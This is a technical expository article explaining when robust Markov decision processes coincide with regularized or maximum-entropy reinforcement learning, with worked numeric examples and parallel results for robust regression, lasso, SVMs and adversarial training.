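# The equivalence between robust Markov decision processes and regularized or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

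## Robust and regularized decision problems, and four meanings of "equivalent"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards to make sequences of decisions. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an agent moves between states, picks actions and collects rewards. A robust MDP replaces the single model of the environment with a set of possible models, and the agent plans for the worst one. A regularized MDP keeps a single model but penalizes the agent based on how it chooses actions, most often for acting too predictably.

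The two modifications were developed separately. Robust problems involve an adversary and take a lot of computation to solve, while regularized ones take about as much as ordinary ones. From 2019 onwards, a series of papers proved that the two are closely related, and in some cases identical. But those papers use "equivalent" for several claims of very different strength, and most of the confusion about what regularization achieves comes from conflating these claims.

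### Markov decision processes

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. It also has a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state, and $\pi_s$ is the list of these probabilities in state $s$. Such a policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities in a state are the same at every visit. A history-dependent policy can depend on everything that has happened so far.

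The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. Computing it means solving an equation in which the value of a state depends on the values of its successors, and the tool for this is the Bellman operator:

$$T^\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The operator takes a guess $v$ of each state's value and returns the value of following $\pi$ for one step and then collecting $v$. If it is applied to two guesses, the largest gap between the results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between the guesses. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges, from any starting guess, to its only fixed point, $v^\pi$. If a maximum over actions replaces the average over $\pi$, the fixed point is the value of the best policy. Some deterministic stationary policy always attains this value,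 because a weighted average never exceeds the largest number in it.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works through a three-state example. From a start state the agent moves either to a good state $G$, which pays 1, or to a bad state $B$, which pays nothing, and from either it goes back to the start. Action $a_1$ leads to $G$ with probability $p$, and action $a_2$ with probability $1-p$. A policy that picks $a_1$ with probability $x$ has the value

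$$v(\text{start}) = \gamma\,\frac{xp + (1-x)(1-p)}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $p = 0.8$ and $x = 1$ this comes to 3.79.

The return can also be computed from how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency of these visits, $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$. In the example, the agent spends 5.26 discounted steps at the start, 3.79 in $G$ and 0.95 in $B$, which add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and summing again gives a return of 3.79. For a fixed policy, the return is therefore linear in the rewards. Changing a reward leaves the frequencies the same, so the return changes by exactly the reward change times the frequency. Changing the transition probabilities also changes the frequencies, which is the basic reason uncertain transitions are harder to handle than uncertain rewards.

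### Planning against an adversary

In practice $p$ comes from data, and the estimate may be off. A robust MDP, in the form that Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave it in 2005, specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of rewards and transition kernels, and judges each policy by its worst case:

$$\max_\pi \min_{(P,r)\in\,\mathcal U} \; \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

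The literature describes this as a zero-sum game in which the agent commits to a policy and then an adversary, traditionally called "Nature", picks the model from $\mathcal U$. Usually $\mathcal U$ is a ball around a nominal model, which consists of the estimated rewards and transitions. A larger radius means less trust in the estimate.

Without further conditions, the best policy in this game may have to depend on history, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the agent in the three-state example knows only that $p$ is either 0 or 1. The best stationary policy flips a fair coin and guarantees 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Grand-Clément points out that a policy with memory can do better by flipping the coin once, deducing $p$ from whether the agent ends up in $G$ or $B$, and going to $G$ from then on. This policy guarantees 4.29.

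The advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose values between 0 and 1. At $p = 1/2$ both actions are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn and no policy can earn more than 2.37. The trouble in this example arose because the adversary's original set was not convex, meaning it left out mixtures of its members.

Convexity of the uncertainty set does not guarantee that a robust Bellman operator gives the true worst case. Suppose a policy visits state $A$ and then state $B$, with a reward of $\theta$ in $A$ and $1-\theta$ in $B$, and the adversary picks a single $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is 1 for every $\theta$. But the Bellman operator minimizes separately in each state, so it would use $\theta = 0$ in $A$ and $\theta = 1$ in $B$ and give a worst case of 0, which no model in the set produces.

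Rectangularity rules this out by assumption. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for every state, so that $\mathcal U$ is a product of sets $\mathcal U_s$. It is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for every state-action pair. This second condition is stricter because it prevents the choices for different actions in one state from sharing a limit, which s-rectangularity allows.

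With an s-rectangular set that is also convex and closed, the worst case splits into local problems, and the robust problem has its own Bellman operator:

$$T^{*,\mathcal U} v(s) = \max_{\pi_s} \min_{(P,r)\in\,\mathcal U_s} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The robust Bellman operator is a $\gamma$-contraction, like the ordinary one, and its fixed point is the optimal robust value. When the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, the minimum moves inside the sum over actions, so the adversary solves a separate problem for each action and the agent takes the action with the best worst case. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) presents the operator in this form.

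Randomizing helps the agent only when the adversary's limit couples the actions. Under (s,a)-rectangularity a deterministic optimal robust policy always exists, whereas under s-rectangularity every optimal robust policy may be random. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, each with reward 1. If an adversary can cut each reward by up to 1 (an (s,a)-rectangular set), the agent gets 0 whatever it chooses. If the adversary instead has a total budget of 1 to spread over both actions (an s-rectangular set), it can still reduce any deterministic policy to 0, but choosing each action with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

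Rectangularity also makes the problem tractable, in that polynomial-time methods exist. Without it, solving a robust MDP can be NP-hard, a result that *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) credits to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). However, *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are polytopes are interchangeable with turn-based stochastic games, in which two players alternate moves. Deciding exactly whether the robust value exceeds a threshold is then as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which no polynomial algorithm is known. This is probably compatible with the polynomial-time results, since those concern a fixed discount factor or an approximate answer, and iterative methods slow down as $\gamma$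 approaches 1.

Even in the easy cases, every update contains a minimization, which can require a prohibitive amount of computation according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The practical motive for the equivalence theorems is that if a penalty with a simple formula could replace that minimization, simulating the adversary would take almost no computation.

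### Paying for predictability

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, set up the general theory of the penalized problem. It subtracts a penalty $\Omega(\pi_s)$ from the Bellman operator in every state:

$$T^{\pi,\Omega} v(s) = T^\pi v(s) - \Omega(\pi_s).$$

Here the regularizer $\Omega$ is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The best response to any $v$ is therefore unique. It is also usually random, because the penalized objective is no longer a plain average, which a single action could always maximize.

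Derman and colleagues observe that the value of a policy in such a problem is its ordinary value with the expected reward in each state lowered by $\Omega(\pi_s)$. Regularization does not amount to an ordinary MDP with a different fixed reward table, because the deduction depends on the policy.

The most common regularizer is based on Shannon entropy, $\mathcal H(\pi_s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. With natural logarithms, a fair coin flip has entropy 0.693, a 90/10 choice has 0.325, and a certain choice has 0. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the action choices multiplied by a temperature $\tau$, so its regularizer is $-\tau\mathcal H$.

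A related penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The 90/10 choice has a divergence of 0.368 from a 50/50 choice, which equals the difference between their entropies. When $\pi_0$ is uniform, the KL and entropy penalties differ only by a constant.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ask why anyone should want to optimize the MaxEnt objective when it differs from expected reward. They find the usual explanations weak. For example, if the randomness is meant for exploration, it is odd that many papers train a stochastic policy and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. They argue that MaxEnt RL solves a different problem, one in which the reward is uncertain.

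### Conjugates, support functions and dual norms

Three tools from convex analysis carry nearly all the proofs.

The convex conjugate of $\Omega$ is $\Omega^*(y) = \max_{\pi}\,\langle \pi, y\rangle - \Omega(\pi)$, where $\langle \pi, y\rangle = \sum_a \pi_a y_a$ and, for a policy regularizer, $\pi$ ranges over probability distributions. If $y$ lists the values of the available actions, the conjugate is the best penalized payoff. For example, with $y = (1, 0)$ and the entropy penalty with $\tau = 1$, always choosing the first action yields 1, choosing each action with probability 0.5 yields $0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193$, and the best mixture, $(0.731, 0.269)$, yields 1.313. In general, the conjugate of the entropy penalty is $\tau\log\sum_a e^{y_a/\tau}$, attained by choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{y_a/\tau}$. The optimal regularized Bellman update applies $\Omega^*$ to the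 action values in each state.

Conjugation also runs backwards. For a well-behaved convex $\Omega$, the conjugate of $\Omega^*$ is $\Omega$ again, so that

$$-\Omega(\pi) = \min_{\delta}\,\big[\Omega^*(\delta) - \langle\pi,\delta\rangle\big].$$

The right-hand side has an adversary in it. He subtracts $\delta$ from the rewards and pays a price $\Omega^*(\delta)$ for doing so.

The support function of a set $Z$ is $\sigma_Z(y) = \max_{z\in Z}\langle z, y\rangle$, the largest inner product of $y$ with any member of $Z$. If $Z$ contains just $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, then $\sigma_Z(3,4) = \max(3, 8) = 8$. The support function is the conjugate of a penalty that is zero inside $Z$ and infinite outside, so a hard limit on the adversary is a special case of a penalty.

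When the set is a ball, its support function is the radius times the dual norm, $\|y\|_* = \max_{\|z\|\le 1}\langle z,y\rangle$. For $y = (3,4)$, the dual norm is 5 if the ball is Euclidean, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual. It is $3+4 = 7$ if the ball limits each entry separately (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) and 4 if the ball limits the sum of absolute entries (the $\ell_1$ norm).

Together these turn a robust problem into a penalized one in a single line. If the rewards in a state may be any $r_0 + z$ with $z\in\mathcal R_s$, the worst expected reward for a policy is

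$$\min_{z\in\mathcal R_s}\langle\pi_s, r_0+z\rangle = \langle\pi_s,r_0\rangle - \sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s).$$

The last term is a penalty on the policy. With two actions and a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho_r$, the penalty is $\rho_r$ if the policy always picks the same action and $0.707\rho_r$ if it picks each with equal probability.

### Four claims under one word

Write $J_{\text{rob}}(\pi)$ for the worst-case return of a policy and $J_{\text{reg}}(\pi)$ for its regularized return. Papers use "equivalent", or say that one problem "solves" the other, for any of the following:

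1. The two values agree for every policy: $J_{\text{reg}}(\pi) = J_{\text{rob}}(\pi)$ for all $\pi$.
2. The two problems have the same best policy, though the values may differ elsewhere.
3. The regularized objective is a lower bound: $J_{\text{reg}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{rob}}(\pi)$ for all $\pi$.
4. For a given uncertainty set, some reward function exists for which MaxEnt RL returns the robust policy.

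Claim (1) is the one that deserves the name, and it implies (2) and (3). Derman and colleagues prove it for known transitions and uncertain rewards, with the penalty $\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)$ just derived. Since the equality covers all policies, a half-trained policy carries a robustness guarantee too, and improving one objective improves the other by the same amount. (For uncertain transitions they need a "twice regularized", or R², MDP, whose penalty depends on the value function as well.)

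With claim (2), the guarantee holds only at the optimum. Eysenbach and Levine's hidden-goal problem, which they call the meta-POMDP, shows how much this limits the guarantee, although it concerns regret rather than worst cases. An agent repeats an episode until it happens to produce a target behaviour that it cannot observe, and it tries to minimize the average number of attempts. If the targets have probabilities $p$, the best memoryless policy produces each one with probability proportional to $\sqrt p$, and MaxEnt RL with reward $\tfrac12\log p$ finds this policy, provided the environment allows such a policy.

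Suppose there are two targets with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The optimal policy is $(2/3, 1/3)$, which needs 1.8 attempts on average. A fair coin and the policy $(0.8, 0.2)$ both need 2.0, but their MaxEnt scores are 0.235 and 0.250. The score of a policy that is not yet optimal is therefore a rather weak measure of how well it does the real task. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge the difference and bound it in an appendix, with a term that vanishes at the solution.

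Claim (3) is a lower bound, which need not be exact but holds for every policy. Suppose the true reward may be any member of a set $R$, and some reward function $r^*$ satisfies $\sum_a e^{r^*(s,a) - r'(s,a)} \le 1$ in every state for every $r'$ in $R$. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the MaxEnt objective for $r^*$, at temperature 1, then never exceeds the worst-case return over $R$.

Let $R$ contain $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The largest admissible $r^*$ with equal entries is $(-0.313, -0.313)$. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 then gives a bound of $-0.313 + 0.693 = 0.380$, while the true worst case is 0.5. The bound is valid but loose by 0.12, and maximizing it still gives the right policy in this example.

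Maximizing the lower bound need not maximize the worst-case reward in general. On ten random problems with five actions and five candidate reward functions, Eysenbach and Levine's method of maximizing the bound reached on average 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing uniformly at random reached 60%, and optimizing against the lowest reward for each action reached 56%. These results are encouraging for a method that needs little computation, but they come from a small sample of one-step problems. The best-known result on MaxEnt RL under changed dynamics is also a lower bound, and it has its own conditions.

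Claim (4), which sounds the most sweeping, is Eysenbach and Levine's statement that for any collection of reward functions there is a single reward function whose MaxEnt policy is optimal for the robust problem. To prove it, they take a solution $\pi^*$ of the robust problem and define $r(s,a) = \log\pi^*(a|s)$. The MaxEnt objective is then the expected sum of $\log\pi^*(a|s) - \log\pi(a|s)$ over the steps of an episode. This is minus a KL divergence, so its maximum is zero, reached when $\pi = \pi^*$.

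When $R$ consists of $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the robust policy is $(1/3, 2/3)$, with a guaranteed reward of $2/3$. MaxEnt RL returns the same policy when given the constructed reward $(-1.099, -0.405)$, but constructing that reward required knowing the policy first. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that finding this "magical reward function" still takes robust optimization, and they hope only that the computation might be spread over many uses.

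There are two more reasons not to read much into the theorem. First, the construction never uses the robustness of $\pi^*$. MaxEnt RL will return any policy placed in the logarithm, including the worst one available, so the theorem shows how flexible reward functions are but shows almost nothing about robustness. Second, the construction breaks down, strictly speaking, when the robust policy is deterministic. If $R$ contains only $(2,1)$, the best policy always takes the first action, and the construction assigns the other action a reward of $\log 0$, or minus infinity. No finite reward would work, because a MaxEnt policy with finite rewards gives every action positive probability.

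## The same result in supervised learning: worst-case data errors as a penalty on weights

Statisticians proved equivalences of this kind for prediction problems about two decades before similar results appeared in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples whose correct answers are known. The problem has a single step and no dynamics, so it is easier to see why the equivalence holds and when it fails.

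Linear regression predicts a target $y$ from features $x$ by a weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$. The robust version assumes the recorded features may be wrong by a bounded amount and picks the weights $w$ that minimize the worst-case loss.

### One example

Suppose $x = (1,2)$, $w = (1,1)$ and $y = 2$. The model predicts 3, so the absolute error is 1. An adversary who can shift $x$ by some $\delta$ does most damage by pushing the prediction further up, and the most he can add is the largest value of $\langle w,\delta\rangle$, which is the radius times the dual norm of $w$:

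$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\,|y-\langle w,x+\delta\rangle| \;=\; |y-\langle w,x\rangle| + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

With a Euclidean bound of radius 0.1, the adversary adds 0.0707 to each feature and the loss rises to 1.141. If the adversary can instead move each feature by 0.1 separately, $x$ becomes $(1.1, 2.1)$ and the loss rises to 1.2. The increase equals a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) penalty on the weights in the first case and an absolute-value ($\ell_1$) penalty in the second. This equality holds for every $w$, not only the best one.

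### Many examples

The features of the $n$ examples form a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. The residuals are $z = y - Xw$, and the loss is their unsquared Euclidean length $\|z\|_2$. An adversary who adds an error matrix $\Delta$ to $X$ changes the residuals to $z - \Delta w$. By the triangle inequality, the new length is at most $\|z\|_2 + \|\Delta w\|_2$, and it reaches this maximum if the adversary can make $\Delta w$ point directly away from $z$.

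Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the adversary move each feature's column by a Euclidean distance of up to $c_i$, with no joint limit across features. He can then align every column with the residuals, and the worst-case loss is exactly

$$\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_i c_i|w_i|.$$

This is the lasso, a standard regression method with an $\ell_1$ penalty, except that the lasso normally squares the loss. If the residuals are $(3,4)$, the weights are $(1,1)$ and each $c_i$ is 0.1, the worst-case data errors change the residuals to $(3.12, 4.16)$ and raise the loss from 5 to 5.2.

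If the adversary instead has one budget for the whole matrix, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), the penalty is $\rho\|w\|_2$ and the loss becomes 5.141. Xu and colleagues recover this as a special case of their theorem and credit the formulation to El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997).

The adversary gives a reason why the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose the other features leave residuals that point in the direction $(1,0)$, and a further feature has the column $(0.05, 1)$. Its correlation with the residuals is 0.05. An adversary who can move the column by 0.1 can cancel that correlation or reverse its sign, so any nonzero weight on the feature increases the worst-case error. Under a Frobenius bound, the adversary moves a column less when its weight is smaller, so a tiny weight on the feature is still worthwhile.

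Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) prove the general version in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization in linear and matrix regression*. If the loss is any norm $g$, the penalty is any norm $h$, and the adversary can choose any matrix $\Delta$ that satisfies $g(\Delta v)\le\rho\,h(v)$ for all $v$, then the worst-case loss is $g(z)+\rho\,h(w)$ for every residual $z$ and weight vector $w$. Every norm penalty therefore protects against some set of data errors.

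But different sets of data errors can lead to the same penalty. With Euclidean loss, bounding the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ by $\rho$ gives the penalty $\rho\|w\|_2$, and so does bounding only its largest singular value by $\rho$. The second bound allows many more matrices, and the penalty's robustness guarantee holds for that larger set.

### Classification and the total budget

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that labels a point by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle+b$. Its training loss is the hinge loss, $\max[1-y(\langle w,x\rangle+b),\,0]$ with $y=\pm1$, which is zero for points on the correct side with some margin to spare. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that

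$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big[1-y_i(\langle w,x_i-\delta_i\rangle+b),0\big] \;=\; c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i\max\big[1-y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b),0\big]$$

for every $w$ and $b$. (The usual SVM squares the norm of the weights, which changes only the coefficient.) The theorem has two conditions.

The formula is exact only if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Then every classifier gets at least one point wrong, and the adversary can use the entire budget on that point, where each unit of movement adds the full $\|w\|_*$ to the loss. On separable data, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For example, with a positive point at 3, a negative point at $-3$, $w=1$ and $b=0$, an adversary with a budget of 1 can move the positive point to 2, where its loss is still 0. The worst-case loss is 0, but the formula gives 1. This matters in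 practice because the popular Gaussian kernel maps the data into a much larger feature space, where they are always separable.

The adversary must also have a single budget for all examples. If the adversary can move each of $m$ examples by $c$, the total movement can reach $mc$ and the penalty can be $m$ times as large. Xu and colleagues attribute the excessive caution of earlier robust classifiers to this. A shared budget of $c$ gives the same penalty however the adversary divides it, even if the adversary may disturb only one example.

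The theorem also suggests how to choose the coefficient. The penalty is linear in $c$, so if the total disturbance is uncertain but has a known distribution, the right coefficient is the mean of that distribution.

A third kind of adversary changes the distribution of the data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other, and a Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a given distance of the training data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and co-authors developed this version in several works, including *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017). If the adversary can move features but not labels, and the features can take any value, then for the absolute and hinge losses the worst average loss over a ball of radius $\rho$ is again the training loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$.

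The separability condition is no longer needed because the adversary can now split an example, moving only part of its mass. In the example with points at 3 and $-3$, let the radius be 0.1. Moving 1% of the total mass from 3 a distance of 10 in the wrong direction gives that mass a loss of 8, which adds 0.08 to the average. Moving 0.1% a distance of 100 adds 0.098, and the increase approaches the formula's value of 0.1 as the mass shrinks and the distance grows. Moving one observation in a thousand by 100 units doesn't look much like measurement error, so the exact equality depends on a rather implausible worst case.

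### Squared loss

All the results so far use losses that grow at a constant rate. With squared loss, as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write it, an adversary who moves each example separately by up to $\rho$ produces the average of

$$\big(|y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle|+\rho\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives a cross term, $2\rho\,|y_i-\langle w,x_i\rangle|\,\|w\|_*$, which multiplies the error by the norm of the weights. In the one-example problem with the Euclidean bound, the squared loss rises from 1 to 1.303, an increase of 0.303. If the target had been 1 instead of 2, the error would have been 2, and the loss would have risen from 4 to 4.586, an increase of 0.586 for the same weights. No penalty on the weights alone can produce both increases. Over the Wasserstein ball just described, the worst squared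 loss is infinite, because squared loss grows faster than the distance moved, so moving a tiny mass very far can raise the expected loss without limit.

The lasso squares its loss, so its robust interpretation is weaker than the derivation above suggests. Xu and colleagues note that the squared and unsquared problems coincide up to a change of coefficient, and *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls them essentially equivalent. Comparing the optimality conditions shows that a radius $\rho$ corresponds to a lasso coefficient of $2\rho\|z\|_2$, where $z$ is the vector of residuals at the solution. The two problems then share a solution, but their objective values differ elsewhere, and the radius that matches a given coefficient is unknown until the model is fitted.

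If the robust solution fits the data perfectly, the conversion fails, because $\|z\|_2=0$. Take a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$. The robust loss, $|1-w|+\rho|w|$, is smallest at $w=1$ for any radius below 1 and at $w=0$ for any radius above 1. The squared lasso with coefficient 0.2 returns $w=0.9$, which no radius singles out. (At a radius of exactly 1, all weights between 0 and 1 tie.)

### Mismatched matrix norms

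Even with unsquared loss, worst-case data errors act as a penalty on the weights alone only for some sets of allowed errors. Suppose the adversary can change every entry of $X$ by up to 0.1, the weights are $(1,1)$, and there are two examples. The adversary can then move each residual by up to 0.2. Residuals of $(3,4)$ become $(3.2, 4.2)$ in the worst case, and their length goes from 5 to 5.280. Residuals of $(0,5)$ become $(0.2, 5.2)$, and their length goes from 5 to 5.204. The weights and the original loss are the same in both cases, but the increases are 0.280 and 0.204, so the increase again depends on the residuals as well as the weights.

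Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that for this set the increase lies between $\rho\|w\|_1$ and $\sqrt n\,\rho\|w\|_1$, which are 0.2 and 0.283 in this example. With 10,000 examples, the bounds differ by a factor of 100. If the loss is the sum of the absolute residuals or the largest of them, the increase is exactly $n\rho\|w\|_1$ or $\rho\|w\|_1$, respectively. Which penalty is exact therefore depends on the loss as well as on the errors.

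It is often more natural to assume that errors arise separately in each example, but the column bound behind the lasso lets the adversary coordinate a feature's errors across all examples to match the pattern of the residuals.

Two claims in Bertsimas and Copenhaver need correcting. The first is that the elastic net, which adds an $\ell_1$ and an $\ell_2$ penalty, is exactly robust to a bound on each entry plus a Frobenius bound. Their own inequality for entrywise bounds contradicts this, but the claim holds if the bound is on each column instead of each entry. The second is that when equality fails, the robust solutions for all radii and the regularized solutions for all coefficients may have no point in common. Their example has one weight, targets $(1,1,1)$ and inputs $(2,1,0)$, and they give the robust solution as $3/5$ for every radius. Recalculating gives $(3-\rho)/(5+\rho^2)$ for radii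 $\rho$ up to 3. At radius 1 this is $1/3$, which also solves the penalized problem with a coefficient of about 1.07. More generally, the two sets share the zero solution, because a large enough radius or coefficient sets every weight to zero. The weaker claim that a given robust solution need not solve any penalized problem is plausible for models with several weights.

### What adversarial training of linear models does

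Adversarial training fits a model to examples that an adversary has perturbed, usually each one separately. Ribeiro and colleagues study it for linear regression with squared loss, so both obstacles above apply. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result still matches a familiar method.

When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the data perfectly. The one with the smallest dual norm provably solves the adversarial problem if and only if the radius is at or below a threshold computable from the data. Ridge regression (squared loss with a squared $\ell_2$ penalty) and the lasso approach such a fit only as their penalty coefficients go to zero. Adversarial training with a small radius therefore gives the same solution as a vanishing penalty. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarial method dropped abruptly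 to zero at the predicted threshold, whereas the errors of ridge and lasso declined smoothly. Once the radius reaches $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, every weight is zero.

Between the two extremes, they prove that a bound on the error in each feature gives a match with the lasso, and argue that similar reasoning connects a Euclidean bound with ridge regression. The lasso result requires targets that are not negative, features with mean zero, and weights small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Each absolute error is then the target minus the prediction, and the predictions average to zero, so the average absolute error equals the average target whatever the weights are. The cross term therefore reduces to a constant times $\|w\|_*$. There is no closed formula for converting the radius into the penalty coefficient. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, adversarial training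 and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights over the range of penalties.

Their last main result is that the radius can be chosen without knowing the size of the noise in the targets. The standard error bound for the lasso requires a penalty coefficient proportional to that size, which is usually unknown. For adversarial training with a bound on the error in each feature, the required radius is $3\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty/\|\varepsilon\|_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the radius stays the same. In their experiments, though, the training radius that worked best was not always the radius of the attack at test time, so it is risky to treat the radius as a literal description of the expected errors, even in a model this simple.

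### Neural networks

For a nonlinear model, the adversary's best move depends on how the loss changes around each input. If the radius $\rho$ is small, the loss is nearly linear within it, and the worst case is approximately the original loss plus $\rho$ times the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. For a linear model with absolute loss, this gradient is $w$ or $-w$, which recovers the exact result. For a neural network, the gradient changes with the input, so a penalty on the weights can't replace the gradient term.

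In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao and Chen (2017) prove that, for a broad class of losses, optimizing for the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is asymptotically equivalent to adding a gradient-norm penalty. They use this result to regularize the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data by competing against another.

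The approximation can miss an attack completely at a finite radius. Consider a unit that outputs $10\max(x-1,0)$, with a target of 0 and an input of 0.95. The loss and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty is zero. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can move the input to 1.05, which raises the loss to 0.5.

### From one prediction to a sequence of decisions

Derman and colleagues point out that regression and classification are one-step MDPs. A one-step choice between actions with uncertain rewards is easier than regression, because the objective applies no square, hinge or norm over many residuals to the payoff. The support-function penalty is therefore exact for any closed and bounded set of rewards.

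The penalties add up over many steps, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a penalty of 0.1 in every state lowers the return by 1. Rectangularity bounds the error in each state separately, like the separate bound on each example that makes robust classifiers very conservative. In classification, a budget shared across examples can avoid this, but a robust MDP with a budget shared across states generally no longer has a Bellman recursion.

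Supervised learning has no counterpart to uncertain transitions, where the harm from an error depends on the values of the states it leads to.

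## Uncertain rewards: how the shape of the set fixes the penalty

In a one-step choice, uncertain rewards lower a policy's worst-case payoff by $\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)$. The same penalty is exact in a full MDP if the transitions are known and the reward set is s-rectangular. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves this as its first theorem.

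The proof is short if the return is written in terms of visits. Let $\mu(s)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$. Changing the rewards from $r_0$ to $r_0+z$ doesn't change where the agent goes, so the return becomes

$$J(\pi, r_0+z) = J(\pi,r_0) + \sum_s \mu(s)\,\langle \pi_s, z_s\rangle.$$

The adversary minimizes the last sum. Rectangularity lets him choose $z_s$ separately in each state, and the weights $\mu(s)$ are never negative, so he can do no better than to minimize $\langle\pi_s,z_s\rangle$ everywhere. By the definition of the support function, this minimum is $-\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)$, and therefore

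$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = J(\pi,r_0) - \sum_s \mu(s)\,\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s).$$

The right-hand side is the return of a regularized MDP with $\Omega_s(\pi_s)=\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s)$. The worst-case $z_s$ doesn't depend on where the agent started, so the two value functions agree in every state for every policy.

The published proof is longer. It describes the robust value as the largest $v$ that satisfies $v\le T^\pi v$ for every model in the set, reduces these constraints to one worst-case constraint per state, and evaluates that constraint with a general duality theorem. The duality theorem is not needed here, but the constraint formulation carries over to uncertain transitions, where the visits do change. The 2023 version by Derman and colleagues corrects a mistake in the original proof of the first step, and the results still hold.

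The reward set doesn't need to be convex. For a fixed policy, the payoff is linear in the rewards, so adding mixtures of existing members to the set can't lower the worst-case payoff.

If $\mathcal R_s$ is a ball of radius $\rho_r$, the penalty is $\rho_r\|\pi_s\|_*$, the radius times the dual norm of the action probabilities. Derman and colleagues state this as a corollary for the Euclidean norm and extend it to any norm in an appendix.

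### A Euclidean ball in one state

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with nominal rewards 1 and 0.8, and the reward vector may lie anywhere within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. If $x$ is the probability of the first action, the worst-case payoff is

$$x + 0.8(1-x) - 0.5\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2}.$$

Always choosing the first action guarantees 0.5, and a fair coin guarantees 0.546. The best policy is about $(0.647, 0.353)$, which guarantees 0.561.

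The adversary's best response to this policy is to subtract $0.5\,\pi/\|\pi\|_2$, or $(0.439, 0.239)$, which leaves a reward of 0.561 for both actions. Every policy then earns 0.561, so the agent can't gain by changing its probabilities. The adversary can't gain either, because it has already moved the rewards by the full radius in the most damaging direction.

This indifference leads to a formula for the best policy in any state. Let $q(s,a)$ be the nominal reward of an action plus the discounted robust value of the states it leads to. Against a Euclidean ball, the optimal robust value $v(s)$ solves

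$$\sum_a \max\big(q(s,a)-v(s),\,0\big)^2 = \rho_r^2,$$

and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\max(q(s,a)-v(s),0)$. In the example, $q$ exceeds $v$ by 0.439 and 0.239, and dividing by their sum gives the probabilities above.

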